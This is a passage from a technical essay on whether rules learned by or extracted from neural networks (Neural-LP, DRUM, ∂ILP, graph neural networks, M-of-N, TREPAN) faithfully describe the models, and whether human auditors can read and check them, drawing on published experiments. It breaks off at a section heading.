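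On the FB15K-237 and NELL-995 benchmarks, the rules often derived less than 3% of the predicted facts. On WN18RR they typically derived 5% to 30%. Coverage tended to fall as the score threshold rose, and at 0.5 it was zero on every benchmark. This happens because the score of a three-relation rule is a product of seven weights, and seven weights of 0.5 give only about 0.008. The scores of all the rules for one relation also add up to 1, so fewer than ten of them can exceed a threshold of 0.1. Most of the model's predictions come from adding up many small contributions, which a list of its strongest rules leaves out.

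Wang and colleagues found the same in DRUM, whose extracted rules covered less than 7% of its predictions on the same 12 benchmarks. All the extracted rules are sound, so someone who audited either model by reading them would find nothing wrong, but would still have no explanation for most of the model's predictions.

### Replacing sums with maximums

Tena Cucala and colleagues repaired Neural-LP by replacing every sum in its computation with a maximum, including the sums inside the matrix products. In the resulting model, max-Neural-LP, a fact's score is the score of the highest-scoring rule that matches, however many times it matches. A fact therefore passes the threshold exactly when at least one matching rule scores above it. The original extraction procedure lists exactly the rules that score above its cutoff, so the extracted rules are faithful to the model if the cutoff equals the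 threshold.

Tena Cucala and colleagues describe the new model's performance as on a par with the old one's, but on individual benchmarks it was sometimes much better and sometimes much worse. In tests with equal numbers of true and false facts, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 65.5% on one NELL-995 benchmark and fell from 46.0% to 17.0% on one WN18RR benchmark. Both models missed most of the true facts on many benchmarks, partly because many of these facts link entities more than three steps apart.

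Faithful programs can also be very long. The best prediction threshold for max-Neural-LP was typically around 0.00001. Because the scores for one relation add up to 1, as many as 100,000 rules for that relation could exceed this threshold, and a faithful program has to include every rule that does.

### Faithful rules for DRUM

Wang and colleagues first tried making the rule language more expressive while leaving the DRUM model unchanged. They let rules require that two variables stand for different objects, which makes counting possible. The model with a threshold of 1.5 then has a faithful rule, which contains the chain from contact to diagnosis twice and requires the two contacts to be different people. The rule therefore derives flu for Alice only if at least two of her contacts have it.

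The data can contain any number of matches, but the program only has to count until one rule's matches pass the threshold by themselves. The program is therefore finite, but it may not be readable. For example, with a threshold of 0.1 and a rule score of 0.001, one extracted rule could contain 101 copies of the same chain.

Extraction is also computationally impractical because the algorithm goes through every combination of match counts for every chain. With 12 relations, each usable in both directions, there are 600 chains of one or two relations. Even if each chain could only match or not match, there would be 2^600 combinations, or more than 10^180.

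One way around this is to accept a weaker guarantee than faithfulness. For a fixed dataset, Wang and colleagues extract one rule for each fact the model predicts. These rules are sound on every dataset but complete only on that dataset, which may be enough if the data rarely change. Extraction took less than three minutes on every benchmark.

They also restricted the model in two ways. SMDRUM uses maximums within each sub-model but adds up the sub-models, so it can combine evidence from different chains. It has a faithful program without inequalities, but extracting it can take exponential time. MMDRUM uses maximums throughout, and its faithful program is a list of single chains that is easy to extract. But MMDRUM can't express a rule such as "a person is a citizen of a country if they were born there and live there", which needs two separate links between the person and the country.

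The table shows F1 scores in percent for four of the 13 benchmarks. F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of correct facts that the model finds.

| Benchmark | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237, version 1 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| NELL-995, version 1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| WN18RR, version 2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

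The most restricted model did best on the family data, where single chains express most of what there is to learn. On the NELL-995 benchmark, it found only 19% of the correct facts, while DRUM found 76%. How much accuracy a model loses by being faithful therefore depends heavily on the data, and a user cannot know the loss before training both models.

### Graph neural networks without a single sound rule

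Graph neural networks are another common way to complete knowledge graphs. They give each entity a list of numbers and update it over several layers, combining it with the lists of the entity's neighbours. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) studied a version of a popular type, R-GCN, that adds up the neighbours' lists with different weights for each relation.

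Some of these weights are negative, so a new fact can lower a score and remove a prediction, whereas adding facts never removes a Datalog conclusion. Morris and colleagues used this difference to rule out all possible rules for an output at once. They looked for a chain of relations along which new entities would lower the output's score. Given such a chain, they can take any rule for that output and any dataset on which it applies, then attach new entities until the model no longer makes the prediction. The rule still derives it, so the rule is unsound.

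Every output of every R-GCN that Morris and colleagues trained in the standard way had such a chain, which proves that none of these models had any sound Datalog rules. This was true even on datasets they had filled with the consequences of very simple rules, such as "if R holds between two entities, so does S". On one of these datasets, the model reached 99.66% accuracy.

Morris and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is weak evidence that a model has learned the underlying rules. The result is less informative about how the models behave on ordinary data, because the proof can attach any number of entities. A rule could therefore match the model on every graph a user is likely to supply and still be unsound. They suggest looser definitions of soundness as future work.

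### Checking one rule, and the price of making it possible

For outputs that new facts can never lower, Morris and colleagues use a simple test that settles whether a rule is sound. Take a rule with three variables:

1. List every way of assigning three made-up names to the variables, including assignments that give several variables the same name. There are 27, but only five differ in more than the choice of names.
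2. For each of these, build a tiny dataset containing only the rule's conditions.
3. Run the model on it and see whether it predicts the rule's conclusion.

If the model predicts the conclusion on all five tiny datasets, the rule is sound on datasets of any size, because any dataset where the rule applies contains a copy of one of the five, and the remaining facts cannot lower the score. If the model fails on one of them, that dataset is a counterexample. This check takes less computation than most guarantees about neural networks.

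The test requires outputs that never fall, and the simplest way to get them is to set every negative weight to zero during training. Morris and colleagues also tried zeroing only the smallest weights, until more than a chosen share of the outputs could no longer fall. They tested these partial versions on a dataset they built from both ordinary rules and rules with exceptions, such as "if R(x, y) holds and S(y, z) does not, then T(x, y)".

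| Outputs that new facts cannot lower | Accuracy | Ordinary rules in the data that are sound for the model |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 0% | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 30% |
| All (no negative weights) | 66.9% | 52% |

A model without negative weights cannot learn exceptions, so here it lost 22 percentage points. Where the data contained no exceptions, the restriction did little harm and often helped. On one dataset based on FB15K-237, accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.5%. Accuracy also rose on all three standard benchmarks, though Morris and colleagues attribute the benchmark gains partly to a shortage of useful data for setting the prediction threshold.

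### Networks that average, and networks that compare pairs

Many graph neural networks average the values of an entity's neighbours instead of adding them up. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, found that removing negative weights helps much less with these networks. Such a network can learn to predict a property exactly when at least half of an entity's neighbours have some other property. First-order logic cannot express that condition, even though it allows "not" and "every", so some of these networks have no faithful first-order program.

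The sound rules are also very crude. Suppose the rule is that anyone with an infected contact is at risk. Each healthy contact brings the average infection among a person's contacts closer to zero, but the rule still applies. The model's predictions can match the rule in every case only if it predicts risk for anyone with any contact. More generally, Morris and Horrocks prove that any sound rule in a broad class of rules without negation follows from simpler sound rules that mention only the entity's own properties and whether it has a neighbour of a given kind.

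One experiment used data containing the consequences of symmetry rules, such as "if x is related to y, then y is related to x". The averaging network without negative weights was 100% accurate but had an average of 0.4 sound rules in the class. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, a summing network without negative weights had also reached 100% accuracy, and every rule used to generate the data was sound for it.

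The few sound rules were still useful for finding errors. On simulated university records, where the averaging network was 91.5% accurate, one sound rule had no conditions and classified every entity as a publication. The network had learned this because publications in the data have no incoming links. The test accuracy did not reveal this error, whereas the rule's soundness proves that the model makes it on every dataset.

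The networks in both sets of experiments could predict a link only between two entities that already appeared together in some fact. A more common design computes a list of numbers for each entity and then feeds any two lists to a scoring function. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) shows how to extract faithful programs from some such networks. The method requires non-negative weights and a scoring function whose output never falls when the numbers in the lists rise. This excludes popular distance-based functions, including the one in TransE.

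This design has a cost that the grandparent rule makes clear. If the network takes the maximum over neighbours, it computes X's list and Y's list separately, and the scoring function cannot tell whether X's child and Y's parent are the same person. The grandparent rule can therefore be sound for the network only if a looser rule is sound too, for example:

```
grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z1), parent(Z2, Y)
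```

This makes anyone with a child a grandparent of anyone with a parent. The program for a network of this kind can match the network exactly even when the network cannot learn the grandparent rule, one of the simplest in the field.

### Which restrictions buy faithfulness

The next table compares the main restrictions. The entries for networks that take maximums or sums include earlier results by Tena Cucala and colleagues, who found that the matching rules are tree-shaped, meaning their conditions branch outwards and never rejoin.

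| Restricted model | Faithful rules | What the model gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-LP or DRUM with maximums throughout | Single chains | Counting matches and combining chains |
| DRUM with maximums only within sub-models | Several chains joined by "and" | Counting matches |
| Graph network with maximums and no negative weights | Tree-shaped rules | Counting neighbours and learning exceptions |
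| Graph network with sums and no negative weights | Tree-shaped rules with inequalities | Learning exceptions |
| Graph network with averages and no negative weights | None in first-order logic for some models | Learning exceptions |

Each restriction that works removes a kind of reasoning that the rule language cannot express, or cannot express briefly, so the vocabulary limit now applies to the model itself. Human judgement often involves counting and exceptions. A doctor may worry more after a second infected contact, and a lawyer may set a rule aside when an exception applies. A richer logic could express both, but its rules would be longer and harder to extract.

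Matching the accuracy of Neural-LP or DRUM is also a modest achievement now. *Structure-Internalized Rule Language Model for Faithful Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) reports that DRUM ranked the correct entity in its top ten in 47% to 60% of cases on the four FB15K-237 benchmarks that test on entities absent from training. The best version of the paper's new model did so in 71% to 75% of cases.

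Some recent work builds the formula into the network from the start. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), the formula matches the network exactly if every neuron meets a certain condition, and otherwise approximates it with a measurable error. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) compares the formula with the intended relation as well as with the network. One of its learned circuits decides whether a path of at most six steps connects two points in a graph, by combining circuits for paths of at most two and at most four steps. The researchers extracted the circuit's formula and proved that, on every finite graph of the kind they specified, it holds if and only if such a path exists. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate, and it was possible only because "connected within six steps" has a precise definition to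 compare the formula with.

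## Whether people can read and check the rules

Rules can match a model exactly and still be useless to the person who has to read them. Their value to that person depends on their comprehensibility, which is how well people can use them to predict, explain or find faults in a system's behaviour. Measuring this requires testing people, but researchers commonly rely on a result making sense to them, as Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Developers of rule learners tend to print a few learned rules and explain what each one means.

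Wolfson and Acar studied ∂ILP for fraud detection because that industry needs explanations, and they warn that very large rules do not help practitioners. But the measures they list, such as precision and recall, all assess how well the rules classify transactions. Later research would have to establish whether fraud analysts can read the rules.

### Working out what an invented predicate means

∂ILP does not give its invented predicates meaningful names. In its program for even numbers, the helper that appeared earlier as "plus_two" originally had the name "pred":

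```
pred(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y)
```

Here succ(X, Z) means that Z is the next number after X, so a reader can work out that Y is two above X by following the rule once. Another of ∂ILP's tasks takes more work. The data describe points joined by arrows, and the program must find the points from which a path of arrows leads back to the start. Evans and Grefenstette print this solution:

```
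target(X)  ← pred(X, X)
pred(X, Y) ← edge(X, Y)
pred(X, Y) ← pred(X, Z), pred(Z, Y)
```

The predicate "pred" appears in its own definition, so following the rule once does not reveal its meaning. The reader has to guess a meaning and test it, perhaps on a small graph with arrows from a to b, b to c, and c to a. The second rule gives pred(a, b), pred(b, c) and pred(c, a). The third rule combines pred(a, b) and pred(b, c) into pred(a, c), then combines that with pred(c, a) to get pred(a, a).

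This suggests that "pred" means "there is a path from X to Y". To confirm this, the reader must check that each rule is true under this meaning and that the rules cover paths of every length. Both hold, because a single arrow is a path, two joined paths make a path, and every longer path is made of shorter ones.

Some learned predicates do not correspond to any familiar idea. When ∂ILP learned to tell whether the left of two digit images showed the smaller number, it found several correct programs, including these two:

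```
Program A
target()    ← image2(X), pred1(X)
pred1(X)    ← image1(Y), pred2(Y, X)
pred2(X, Y) ← succ(X, Y)
pred2(X, Y) ← pred2(Z, Y), pred2(X, Z)

Program B
target()    ← image2(X), pred1(X)
pred1(X)    ← succ(Y, X), pred2(X, Y)
pred2(X, Y) ← succ(Y, X), image1(Y)
pred2(X, Y) ← succ(Y, X), pred2(Y, Z)
```

In program A, pred2 means "less than". In program B, pred2(X, Y) means that X is one above Y and Y is at least as large as the number in the left image. Evans and Grefenstette call program B less readable and compare it to a ladder that starts at the left number and keeps going up. The two programs have the same number of rules and almost the same number of conditions, so length does not explain the difference. Program A is easier to read because people already have the concept of "less than". Training rewards only correct answers, so ∂ILP does not favor the readable program.

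Even experts can misdescribe a short program. The rules ∂ILP learned for divisibility by three include a helper predicate that holds when the second number is three greater than the first. Evans and Grefenstette say the first is three greater than the second, and they make the same mistake with the helper for divisibility by five. The programs still work, but anyone who relied on the description would misunderstand them.

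Evans and Grefenstette concede that programs become harder to read as they grow and include more invented predicates, but they argue that even a complicated logic program is easier to understand than a large array of numbers. This is surely right for small programs, but a program can meet that standard and still be too hard to understand for a safety audit.

### High scores for wrong rules

The rules that Neural-LP and DRUM learn from knowledge graphs contain no invented predicates, so each one is fairly easy to follow. But there are many of them, and a reader will probably start with the highest-scoring ones. A rule's score is the product of the weights along its chain, which can give wrong rules high scores.

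In the earlier example of a model learning who is an aunt, equal weights gave the wrong rule "wife of a parent" the same score as the correct rules. With unequal weights, shown here in brackets, it can even outscore a correct rule:

| | of a parent (0.7) | of an uncle (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sister (0.6) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Wife (0.4) | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The correct rule "wife of an uncle" gets the lowest score. The wrong rule "wife of a parent" scores more than twice as high, because it combines the high weight of "parent" with a weight that "wife" received elsewhere.

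Sadeghian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Any two rules of the maximum length are connected by a series of rules that changes one relation at a time, and no rule in the series scores lower than the lower-scoring of the two. Replacing a rule's relations one at a time with the highest-weighted relation at each position never lowers its score. Doing this to both rules leads to the same top-scoring rule, so the two sets of replacements together form the series. If a relation has only two correct rules, each with three conditions and none in common, the series must contain at least two wrong rules.

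A table of scores built by multiplying one list of weights per step has rank one. DRUM adds several such tables, one for each sub-model. Sadeghian and colleagues prove that, with enough sub-models, some choice of weights gives any set of rules any desired scores without including unwanted rules. The proof does not guarantee that training will find those weights.

The problem shows up in the rules Neural-LP learned from a dataset of family relations. Two of its top three rules for "son" are wrong, as are two of its top three for "wife". The second-ranked rule for "son" is:

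```
son(B, A) ← brother(B, A)
```

This makes every brother a son. Sadeghian and colleagues explain that it scores highly because it shares "brother" with the top rule, which correctly identifies the brother of someone's son as another son. The top rule for "wife" is wrong in a different way:

```
wife(C, A) ← husband(A, B), husband(B, C)
```

The rule requires B both to have a husband and to be a husband. It probably matches nobody in this dataset, so it does little harm, but the rule for "son" produces a false fact for every brother. Readers need to know something about the data to tell which mistakes are harmful.

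DRUM's printed rules don't have this kind of mixing, but not all of them are strictly true. Its top rule for "brother" makes a man the brother of anyone who shares an uncle with him, although the two could be cousins.

Sadeghian and colleagues also ran a small test with two computer science students, who did not know which system had produced which rules. The students went down each ranked list and marked the first rule they thought was wrong. The table gives the number of correct rules before that point.

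| Relation | Neural-LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| Father | 2 | 5 |
| Sister | 3 | 10 |
| Uncle | 6 | 6 |

The result fits the theorem, but it comes from two readers and three of the dataset's 12 relations. It also measures only whether the listed rules looked right, so a list could get a perfect score while leaving out an important rule.

### Testing people on learned programs

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a criterion for "ultra-strong" machine learning: the system must teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the training data alone. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) designed an experiment to test for this, and also tested what makes logic programs hard to read.

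The first main experiment involved 78 cognitive science students who had taken at least one course in Prolog, a logic programming language. Each student saw a family tree and four programs, which defined "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor". Each program called its relation "p". Some students also saw meaningless symbols in place of the words "father" and "mother". The students answered seven questions about each program and tried to give "p" a meaningful name.

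| Program | Students who named it correctly | Average score out of 7, correct name | Average score out of 7, wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Only the definition of "ancestor" referred to itself, as many of ∂ILP's programs do. Students found it much harder than "great-grandparent", even though it has at most four rules and "great-grandparent" has eight when written without a helper predicate. Those who named it wrongly often chose something too general, such as "related". They scored little better than the 2.5 points expected from guessing on the five yes-or-no questions. "Ancestor" always came last, so tiredness may have contributed.

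Students who found the right name did better on every program, but this does not prove that the name helped them. Muggleton and colleagues point out that working through the questions may have helped students find the name, and asking students to think of a name first did not improve their answers.

Half the programs used an invented predicate that meant "parent". For "great-grandparent", this cut the program from eight rules to three. The invented predicate raised scores by about 1.6 points when the other names were meaningless and the students answered the questions before naming the program, but even this effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Compressing a program therefore did not reliably make it easier to understand.

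The second main experiment tested Michie's standard. Muggleton and colleagues disguised "grandparent" as a problem in made-up chemistry and gave 22 students examples. Only one worked out the correct rules. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw the four rules that Metagol had learned, their average rose to 5.24. Another 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33.

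This is good evidence that learned rules can teach people something they could not find for themselves. But the students still got 25% to 38% of the answers wrong, even though they had only four rules to read and a background in both Prolog and logic. That error rate would be worrying if their job were to approve the rules.

### Explanations that made people worse

Learned rules can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured the effect of an explanation like this:

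```
effect = accuracy after studying examples with the explanation
       − accuracy after studying examples alone
```

A negative effect means people would have done better without the explanation. Ai and colleagues first tested rules for playing noughts and crosses on British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and people recruited online. They found no consistent effect, partly because many of the adults already played well. They then disguised the game as a contest for territory on three islands, changing the pictures but keeping the game's structure.

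The program learned how to win in one, two or three moves. Its rule for winning in two moves is to create two threats at once while leaving the opponent with none. The strategy for winning in three takes seven rules when written out in full. Ai and colleagues translated the rules into English, with some manual adjustments, and added diagrams. They selected 58 people with middling initial scores from 90 online participants and divided them into two equal groups. Both groups practised on the same kinds of positions and saw the correct moves, but only one group saw the translated rules and diagrams.

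The explanations had no clear effect on wins in one move, where the rule added little to what people already knew. They improved performance on wins in two moves (p = 0.028). People who saw the explanations got worse at wins in three moves (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues think these participants had learned only part of the strategy. When asked to describe their reasoning for these positions, nobody gave a high-quality answer.

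Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation must fall within a "cognitive window". It must be simple enough to learn, and applying it must take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. They estimate how hard a program is to learn from the number of programs a learner might have to consider:

```
number of candidates = m^n × p^((1 + j) × n)
```

Here n is the number of rules, m the number of rule patterns, p the number of predicates and j the maximum number of conditions in a rule. In the island game, m is 4, and p and j are both 2. Two rules give 1,024 candidates, four rules give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion.

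Ai and colleagues estimated the limit from the participants' written answers as two rules for the online group and four for a small group of students. They used the same experiment to support the theory, so the limits need testing on new people and problems. Winning in three moves is also harder than winning in two for reasons other than the number of rules. A follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), keeps both conditions as conjectures and looks at whether the order in which people learn concepts can help.

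The participants were reading English and looking at diagrams, so the difficulty did not come from logical notation. Language models can now easily translate rules into fluent prose, but that would not make a seven-rule strategy any shorter. A translation can also be wrong, as Evans and Grefenstette's description of their helper predicates was, and a reader who sees only the prose cannot notice the error.

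### New concepts and "what if" questions

Lage and colleagues studied which features of a rule set slow people down. They asked 900 people, recruited online, to use rules about which meals or medicines suited various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They wrote the rules themselves to imitate machine-learned ones. They analysed the answers of only 367 people, mainly because the others had failed practice questions, so the results apply to people who could already do the task reasonably well.

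Some rule sets defined new concepts and used them in later rules. In a similar experiment, reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), one rule set began by defining an alien as "windy" if it was checking the news or coughing. A reader of a logic program likewise has to learn and remember what an invented predicate means.

New concepts slowed people down the most. Going from one new concept to five added around 20 seconds to the time needed for a correct answer, while longer rule sets added around 10 seconds. Repeating the same conditions in several rules made little difference. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was written out in full each time instead of defined once and given a name. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest the extra definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, which better highlighting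 might fix.

None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because people took more time to avoid mistakes. The type of question did affect accuracy. Participants either predicted a recommendation from the rules, checked a recommendation they were given, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right. They made more mistakes on the last type. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer to these "what if" questions were about a quarter of the odds for predictions when the recommendations were for medicines, and about a fifth when they were for meals. Safety reviewers often need to ask such questions, for example whether a system would still stop if one sensor reading were different.

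### Plausible rules

People who understand a rule may still misjudge whether to believe it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) tested the common assumption that people prefer short rules. Participants saw 158 pairs of machine-learned rules about mushrooms, films, traffic accidents and the quality of life in cities. Most pairs had one short rule and one long rule, and the data supported both about equally well. For example, one short rule identified an edible mushroom by its smell alone, while the long one used its gills, stalk, ring and spores.

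Across the 1,002 judgments, people showed no preference for short rules on any of the four topics, and they found longer rules more plausible for mushrooms and cities. This may be because a short rule can pick out the right cases without describing them well. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" identifies elephants but leaves out most of what people know about them.

Another possible reason is that people misunderstand "and". In logic, adding a condition can only narrow the set of cases a rule covers. In everyday speech, "friends and colleagues" usually means both groups together. A second experiment therefore added questions to the entry quiz in which one rule had conditions that could not both be true. The quiz's failure rate rose from 11% to 31% for the rules about cities and from 13% to 44% for those about mushrooms. Among people who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared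 for cities but remained for mushrooms.

In a third experiment, people saw how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. In one pair, the shorter rule was right for 52% of 995 films, and the longer one was right for 53% of 55 films. The first figure is much more reliable because it is based on 18 times as many films. Across all the pairs, people favoured rules with higher percentages, but the number of films had no noticeable effect on their choices. Showing people a rule's accuracy may therefore give them too much confidence in rules based on little data.

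The participants judged how plausible the rules were and did not have to check whether the rules were correct, so the experiments do not measure how well people detect false rules. But the results suggest that when a rule looks right to an auditor, that is weak evidence that it is correct.

### Following, predicting and noticing what is missing

"Interpretable" covers several abilities, and these experiments test some much more thoroughly than others. One is following a single rule to its conclusion, which people with some training can often do, at least when the rule does not refer to itself.

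Predicting what a whole set of rules will do is harder, because the rules interact. Here is a faulty definition of even numbers:

```
even(X) ← zero(X)
even(X) ← succ(Y, X), odd(Y)
odd(Y)  ← succ(Y, X), even(Y)
```

The first two rules are correct. The last should begin with odd(X), so that a number is odd if it comes after an even one. With the wrong variable, 0 counts as odd as well as even. This makes 1 even, and so also odd, and the error repeats until every number is even. A reader who recognises the pattern could easily miss this.

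An auditor must also notice when a rule is missing. In the payment data that Wolfson and Acar used, fraud occurs only in transfers and cash withdrawals. Suppose a program has several sensible rules about large transfers and none about withdrawals. A reader can follow each rule and correctly predict what the program will do with any transaction, but will notice the gap only if they know that withdrawals matter and look for a rule about them.

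Participants in the experiments described here never had to find a missing rule. The "what if" questions come closest, but they specified which fact to change. An auditor has to decide which changes are worth considering, which is likely to be harder.

### Trained auditors with tools

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, who worked for a short time without help. Defenders of readable rules can reasonably reply that a safety audit would use specialists and give them software and more time.

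A little evidence suggests that training helps. Before their main experiments, Muggleton and colleagues gave the family programs to 16 computer science students at Imperial College London with a strong background in logic and Prolog. Thirteen answered every question correctly, and most could name all the programs, even when "father" and "mother" had been replaced by meaningless symbols. About a third made notes, and some worked out names for the predicates before answering, without being told to. This was a small pilot without a comparison group, and the programs described relationships that everyone knows, so it does not show how well specialists would do with hundreds of rules about an unfamiliar subject.

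The case for tools is stronger, because crisp rules let a computer do much of what the participants found difficult. It can run the rules on any input, so nobody has to predict their conclusions by hand. For instance, Wolfson and Acar's software turns simple learned rules into database queries that can run on a whole table of transactions. A computer can also answer "what if" questions by changing one fact and running the rules again. Muggleton and colleagues suggest that when a reader is slow to name a predicate, the system could show examples of cases where the predicate is true.

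Software can also reveal some missing rules. If the payment data label fraudulent withdrawals, a count of missed cases will show that the program ignores them. This works only for harms that someone has recorded and that the available predicates can describe. If a new kind of fraud depends on information missing from the table, the count will not include it, and the auditor will have to think of it without help from the rules.

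## Extracting rules from ordinary neural networks

∂ILP, Neural-LP and DRUM are designed around rules. Most neural networks contain only numerical weights, but they are often the most accurate models available. Researchers use rule extraction to try to keep that accuracy. They train an ordinary network and then derive rules that describe what it does.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces rule extraction to the late 1980s and sets out the usual classification of methods. Decompositional methods use the weights of each unit to turn it into rules, then combine the results. Pedagogical methods ignore the weights, feed inputs to the network, and learn rules from its outputs. Eclectic methods combine elements of both.

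### Reading the weights: M-of-N

A unit in a standard network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. The obvious way to turn a unit into rules is to search for every combination of inputs that is enough to pass the threshold, but the number of combinations to check doubles with each extra input. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) limited this search and still got more than 300 rules for each of two molecular biology problems.

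Many of those rules were variations on one pattern. Suppose B, C and D each raise a unit's input by the same amount, E lowers it by that amount, and the unit switches on whenever at least three of the conditions "B", "C", "D" and "not E" hold. Expressing this takes four ordinary rules, but only one of the form "at least 3 of these 4". A single rule of the form "at least 5 of these 10" would replace 252 ordinary rules.

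Towell and Shavlik's method, M-of-N, looks for such patterns directly:

1. Group each unit's incoming links by similar weight.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that make no difference to whether the unit switches on.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on.
5. Write each unit as a rule with a weighted sum and a threshold.
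6. Where possible, replace the sum with "at least M of these N conditions".

For example, a unit might have a threshold of 11, three links with a weight of 6.1 and four with a weight of 1.1. Any two large links exceed the threshold with a total of 12.2, but one large link and all four small ones reach only 10.5. The small links therefore never matter, and the rule is that the unit turns on when at least 2 of the 3 large links are active.

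Towell and Shavlik's method assumes that every unit is almost fully on or off, and that training has not changed what the units stand for. They could make the second assumption because they built their networks from textbook rules, so the hidden units already had names. The hidden units in a network that starts from random weights have no names to use in the extracted rules.

In one task, Towell and Shavlik applied M-of-N to a network trained to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The method reduced the network's 3,000 links to nine rules, whose accuracy on new sequences did not differ significantly from the network's. Several of the rules still contained weighted sums, and Towell and Shavlik call them "somewhat murky". Even so, the rules showed that the network had learned to ignore the textbook's conditions about the twist of the DNA helix.

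### Querying the network: TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, which works on any model that can label inputs. It builds a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer:

1. Label all the training examples with the network's answers.
2. Choose the end of a branch where another question could most improve agreement with the network. The score is the share of inputs that reach that point, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
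3. Generate extra inputs that would reach this point and label them with the network, until there are at least 1,000 examples to work with.
4. Choose the question that best separates the network's answers, and try to improve it by turning it into an M-of-N question.
5. End a new branch if almost all inputs that reach it get the same label. Otherwise, return to step 2, until the tree reaches a size limit.

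The third step is TREPAN's main advantage over learning a tree from data, where the examples run out near the ends of the branches. Its weakness is that TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so some artificial inputs may combine values that never occur together.

Craven and Shavlik limited the TREPAN trees to 15 questions and compared them with trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data. "Agreement" is the share of test examples on which the TREPAN tree and the network gave the same answer.

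| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Agreement | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

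On every task the extracted tree was smaller and more accurate than the C4.5 tree, so a network can be worth training even if the only purpose is to get a better tree. The extracted trees are less impressive as descriptions of the network. On promoters, the tree and the network gave different answers for one sequence in seven.

### Fidelity, accuracy and the network's mistakes

That agreement rate is called fidelity. Let R(x) be the rules' answer for an input x, and N(x) the network's answer:

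```
fidelity = (tested inputs where R(x) = N(x)) / (all tested inputs)
accuracy = (tested inputs where R(x) is correct) / (all tested inputs)
```

Fidelity is a much weaker property than the exact faithfulness that Tena Cucala and colleagues proved for some restricted models, because it covers only the tested inputs. Neither formula measures comprehensibility, which is hard to measure, so Craven and Shavlik used tree size as a substitute.

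Zhou argues that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. When the network gets an input wrong, rules that repeat the mistake lose accuracy, and rules that correct it lose fidelity. Rules with 100% fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy, even if more accurate rules exist. Zhou concludes that researchers had confused two goals, and that they should ignore fidelity if they want an accurate, readable model and ignore accuracy if they want to understand the network. Researchers with the second goal have no reason to be pleased when the rules outperform the network, because such rules do not show how the network works.

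*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* applies this to systems that act, and adds that the conflict disappears only if the network is a perfect and unique solution. Uniqueness matters because several actions are often equally good, so two perfect policies can differ.

Towell and Shavlik's results show how large the effect can be. Their second problem was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA when it makes a protein. The M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 93% of the training examples, including 95% of those the network got right but only 31% of those it got wrong. For promoters, the rules agreed with the network on 10% of its errors. The splice-junction rules were also slightly more accurate than the network on new examples, probably because extraction removes weak links that fit quirks of the training data. A biologist would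 welcome this, but a safety auditor is looking for the network's mistakes, and the rules leave most of them out.

Rare failures make the problem worse. Suppose a network makes a million decisions, 100 of them dangerous. The rules match every safe decision but give a safe answer in all 100 dangerous cases:

```
fidelity overall                     = 999,900 / 1,000,000 = 99.99%
fidelity on the dangerous decisions  = 0 / 100             = 0%
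```

In practice an auditor would test a sample, and a random sample of 10,000 decisions has a 37% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones. The measured fidelity would then be 100%. Reporting fidelity separately for dangerous decisions solves this problem only if someone has already identified those decisions.

### What closer agreement costs

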